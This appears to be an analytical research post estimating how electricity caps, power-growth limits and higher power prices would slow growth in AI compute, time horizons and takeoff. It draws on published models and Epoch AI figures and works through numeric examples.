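The Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model don't seem to come with published runs that compare takeoff with and without a limit on electricity. An estimate therefore has to combine how much scarce power slows compute growth with how much slower compute growth slows AI progress. Researchers have studied the second effect more directly, though for compute slowdowns of any cause.

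### From slower compute to slower progress

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a November 2025 research note, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker measure progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls this the time horizon. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of leading AI doubled every seven months.

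Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Y is the time horizon, A the efficiency of algorithms, C training compute and E experiment compute. F can be any smooth function. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so their growth rate settles at λ/β times that of experiment compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, then

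growth rate of Y = η × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

where η is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute have grown at steady exponential rates, so η must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, the time horizon will always grow in proportion to compute. Halving the growth rate of compute (from fourfold to twofold a year, since these rates are logarithmic) halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

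Whitfill and colleagues estimate η at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With compute growing fourfold a year, these values give a doubling time of just under seven months, which matches the historical trend. They also compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, as expected if η is constant. They don't consider this decisive, because they tested only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

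The equation for algorithms has no term for human or AI researchers, so the model excludes software-only feedback. Whitfill and colleagues say the model applies only while compute is the main bottleneck and such feedback has not begun. Adding a term for human researchers changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

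One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information had reported. Spending follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Under this forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the past trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth.

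If η falls as compute rises, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. The flattening line is weak evidence that η does fall. The slowdown in these forecasts comes from a spending plan, but a power shortage that produced the same compute path would have the same effect in the model.

### How lead times grow with scale

Epoch AI has estimated how long developers have to wait for successively larger amounts of compute.

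| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
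| A new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The table spans four tenfold increases in investment and four to five years of lead time, so each increase adds roughly a year. These lead times would slow investment, because investors want to see the returns from one round of spending before they pay for a much larger one. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI wrote this, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

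The size of this delay is uncertain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would postpone the cluster by only about two years. Epoch AI says the delays accumulate but doesn't show the calculation. Elsewhere in the analysis, it gives eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and calls four months plausible.

The estimate of two to three years to build a power plant is also a judgement. The largest American plants have taken two to six years, and Epoch AI chose the low end because AI companies may be able to overcome some of the usual obstacles. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives two to four years for large transformers and reports waits of close to seven years for some gas turbines. Developers can avoid the longest waits by choosing small gas turbines, which according to Epoch AI can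 start running 18 to 24 months after the order, compared with 36 to 48 months for larger and more efficient ones. Two to three years therefore looks realistic for a developer willing to pay more, but optimistic for an ordinary power project.

A delay slows growth only if it gets longer as projects get larger. If power shortages added the same six months to every data centre, compute would arrive six months late and then grow as fast as before. Epoch AI estimates a delay that increases with project size. At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold increase in compute takes 20 months. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, compute would grow 2.4-fold a year, and the proportional rule would reduce growth in the time horizon by nearly 40%. If each took four months longer, compute would grow 3.2-fold a year.

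### A worked example: cap, growth limit and cost

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. A developer has 2 GW of power and wants four times as much compute each year. Its computing equipment becomes 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, so its power has to grow

4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.9 times a year

and passes 45 GW after about three years. The starting power and growth rates are close to OpenAI's at the end of 2025. The 45 GW is the top of the range that Epoch AI gave in 2024 for a single training run in 2030. Here it limits everything the developer does, and it is one and a half times the 30 GW that all the world's AI data centres could draw in late 2025.

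Suppose that the time horizon doubles every four months while compute grows fourfold a year. If a hard cap then stops power at 45 GW, compute can grow only as fast as efficiency, 1.4-fold a year. By the proportional rule, the new doubling time is

4 months × ln 4 / ln 1.4 ≈ 16.5 months

A limit on power growth is less severe once it binds. If power can grow 1.5-fold a year, compute grows 2.1-fold (1.5 × 1.4) and the time horizon doubles every 7.5 months. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast implied a similar rate of growth in American AI power capacity, 47% a year.

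To model power as a cost, suppose that it costs 40% as much as the chips, which is Epoch AI's estimate for 2030, and that the price of power then doubles. The same budget buys 1.4/1.8 times as much compute, or 22% less. In the table below, the growth limit and the higher price apply from the start.

| | No limit | Hard cap at 45 GW | Power grows at most 1.5-fold a year | Price of power doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
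| Compute after 1 year (start = 1) | 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| After 3 years | 64 | 62 | 9.3 | 50 |
| After 4 years | 256 | 86 | 19 | 199 |
| After 6 years | 4,096 | 169 | 86 | 3,186 |
| Eventual doubling time of the time horizon | 4 months | 16.5 months | 7.5 months | 4 months |

After six years, the developer under the growth limit has only half as much compute as the one under the cap, although its time horizon is by then growing more than twice as fast. The growth-limited developer's power takes nearly eight years to reach 45 GW. The date when a limit starts to bind can therefore matter as much as how strict it is. The height of the cap affects only that date, because compute grows 1.4-fold a year once any of these caps binds. A cap of 90 GW would bind eight months later than one of 45 GW, and a cap of 8 GW, Epoch AI's central estimate for one training run, would bind after 16 months.

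The doubled power price causes a delay of just over two months and no lasting change in growth. At today's prices the effect would be smaller, because chips in leading data centres cost about ten times as much as power. Doubling the power price would then delay a developer with a fixed budget by about three weeks. Kim and colleagues find that demand for AI computation responds weakly to price, which would make the delay slightly shorter.

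A developer should therefore be willing to pay twice as much for electricity that arrives more than about two months sooner. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of off-grid supply in the United States, describes data centre companies signing exclusive contracts with power producers to start operating earlier.

A price can restrain compute as much as a cap does, but only if it keeps rising. In year four, a developer with no limit would use 133 GW. Holding its demand to 45 GW through price alone would require electricity to become about eight times as expensive, and about 27 times as expensive a year later. A model that treats energy as a cost with a fixed price therefore can't reproduce the effect of a binding cap. It would need a price that rises steeply as demand approaches the available supply.

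### How quickly the slowdown would arrive

The doubling time of 16.5 months applies to the long run. When the cap first binds, growth in training compute drops at once, but algorithms keep improving for a while because researchers still have plenty of compute relative to the difficulty of the remaining ideas. This lag lasts only months when compute is growing quickly, so Whitfill and colleagues leave it out, but it lasts longer when compute is growing slowly.

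If λ = 1 in their equations, doubling experiment compute doubles the pace of research at a given level of algorithms. The time horizon would then take 6.5 months to double just after the cap binds, 10.5 months after one year, and 12.5 months after two. Progress that used to take one year would take about 2.6 years, instead of the 4.1 that strict proportionality implies. A smaller λ would make the slowdown more gradual.

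The starting value of four months is also somewhat doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a doubling time of nearly seven months for fourfold compute growth. If AI is progressing faster than that without faster growth in compute, something else is contributing, and that contribution might continue under a power cap. With a starting value of seven months, the proportional rule gives 29 months under the cap and 13 under the growth limit.

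### What would removing Epoch AI's cap gain?

In Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, power limits the largest training run in 2030 to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, while chips would allow 9 × 10^29. Without the power limit, the largest run could therefore be 4.5 times as big. At fourfold annual growth, this is worth

ln 4.5 / ln 4 ≈ 1.1 years

The trend in compute also reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, so removing the power cap wouldn't speed up AI's arrival before then. It would let the trend continue until early 2031, when the supply of chips would become the limit.

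The estimate depends on the assumed supplies of power and chips. If both are at the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges, removing the power cap would gain 14 months. If both are at the high ends, it would gain eight months. With the least power and the most chips, it would gain four years. With plentiful power and few chips, it would gain nothing, because chips would already be the limit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, gives a higher figure for chips. By its estimate, training runs could use 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030, while the existing trend requires 10,000 times. The extra factor of ten would equal about 20 months of growth on that trend. The report also projects enough power for training runs of around 10 GW and concludes that energy will probably not stop compute from scaling before the end of the decade. If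 so, the power cap would have little effect before 2030, and the benefit of removing it would come afterwards.

### Chips or money could run out first

In the example, the developer has roughly 60 times its original compute when it reaches 45 GW. OpenAI's 1.9 GW powered about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a similar developer would need around 110 million at that point, more than five times the number chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

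Whether 110 million is feasible depends on how fast the world's chip supply grows. If it triples every year, as it did in 2025, the developer needs about a fifth of the total after three years, up from about 9% at the start. If supply only doubles each year, the developer needs about 70%. Rivals would then probably keep it from reaching 45 GW, and more power stations wouldn't help. If a developer had a fixed share of a chip supply that doubled each year, its time horizon would double every eight months, about the same as under the limit on power growth.

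Money could also run short. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of data centre capacity, expanding from 16 GW to 45 GW in the third year would cost about $860 billion, nearly as much as the whole industry now spends in a year. Some of the slowdown that the example attributes to power would therefore probably happen even if power were plentiful.

### Getting more research from the same power

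A developer that can't get more electricity can shift some to research from other uses. If training, experiments and serving customers each take a third of its compute, it would have 1.5 times as much for training and experiments if it stopped serving customers. Getting the same increase from compute growth would take three and a half months at the old rate, but more than a year under the power cap, where compute grows only 1.4-fold a year.

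Moving compute between experiments and training has a similar effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, raising the training share to half would eventually have the same effect as having 1.7 times as much research compute. Epoch AI expects that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute, even if the total grew more slowly.

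Developers can also rent or buy other companies' machines. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A leading developer could therefore keep adding compute for a few years under a national power limit, at the expense of smaller developers. But much of the remaining compute is under long-term contract, so buying it could be slow and expensive.

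Each of these transfers is a one-time gain, while faster improvements in efficiency would help for longer. If scarce power led chip designers to double efficiency every year instead of improving it 1.4-fold, the time horizon under the cap would double every eight months. Efficiency would have to rise fourfold a year to cancel the cap completely. That is far faster than the past rate of 28%, though designers were not working under a strict power limit then.

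Data centres may also be able to save power outside the chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centres. The rest goes to other computing equipment, networking, cooling and losses. If engineers halved that remainder, the same supply could run about 1.4 times as many chips, which equals one more year of the efficiency gains in the example. They couldn't repeat such a saving many times.

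### Does the limit bind before or after AI automates research?

The proportional rule is most useful before AI can drive its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to that point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Progress would accelerate without more compute or human researchers if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched, and that it is rising. If this is right, a freeze on compute today would still slow progress. The estimate is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so the distance to the threshold is uncertain.

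Once AI automates research, a power limit may have a smaller effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its equation has the form

pace of progress = θ × 10^F × (research compute)^0.5

where F measures capability and rises from 0 to 1 during takeoff. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace, while better AI makes research up to ten times faster on the same machines. With compute growing fourfold a year, takeoff lasts 18 months, the same length that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes from the AI Futures Project.

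Solving this equation with the limits from the worked example gives the following takeoff times:

| Limit from the start of takeoff | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| Power grows 1.5-fold a year | 22 months |
| Power frozen, efficiency rises 1.4-fold a year | 26 months |
| All compute frozen | 32 months |

Freezing power lengthens takeoff by eight months, an increase of somewhat less than half. If the same freeze began when full automation of coding was still a year of normal progress away, it would delay that milestone by about 19 months, even allowing for the gradual slowdown described earlier. In these models, a power limit therefore causes a longer delay if it begins before research is automated than if it begins at the start of takeoff.

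A developer could recover most of the eight months by moving all the compute that serves customers to capability research. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. With the customers' share reassigned, takeoff with frozen power would last 20 months. If the pace of research rose in full proportion to compute, instead of with an exponent of 0.5, the freeze would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to 35. The result therefore depends as much on the exponent as on the number of gigawatts.

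This model treats compute only as something that speeds up research. If more capable AI also needs much more compute to exist at all, a power limit could be far more serious. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines "physical headroom" as the available compute divided by the amount needed for human-level AI. In his illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and the available compute grows about 28% a year. That happens to match the growth from chip efficiency alone if power is frozen.

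In the scenario Burtsev uses, software improvements would take AI from human level to superintelligence in about 12 years if physical capacity were unlimited. Eight times the compute needed for human-level AI is enough to avoid any delay. With twice the compute needed for human-level AI, the capacity for superintelligence arrives after nearly 16 years. With only three-quarters of the compute needed for human-level AI, even human-level AI is delayed.

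A faster takeoff needs more spare compute at the start, because there is less time to build power stations and make chips. In Burtsev's most rapid scenario, software alone would make the same transition in under six months. Physical capacity would grow only about 12% in that time, so the developer would need almost 90 times the compute required for human-level AI before the transition began. If it started with only eight times that requirement, it would have to wait about ten years for the remaining compute.

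That wait follows from the hundredfold requirement, which Burtsev chose as an illustration, not an estimate. If algorithms improved enough during the transition to cut the requirement to eightfold, the same developer could finish in under six months with the power it already had.
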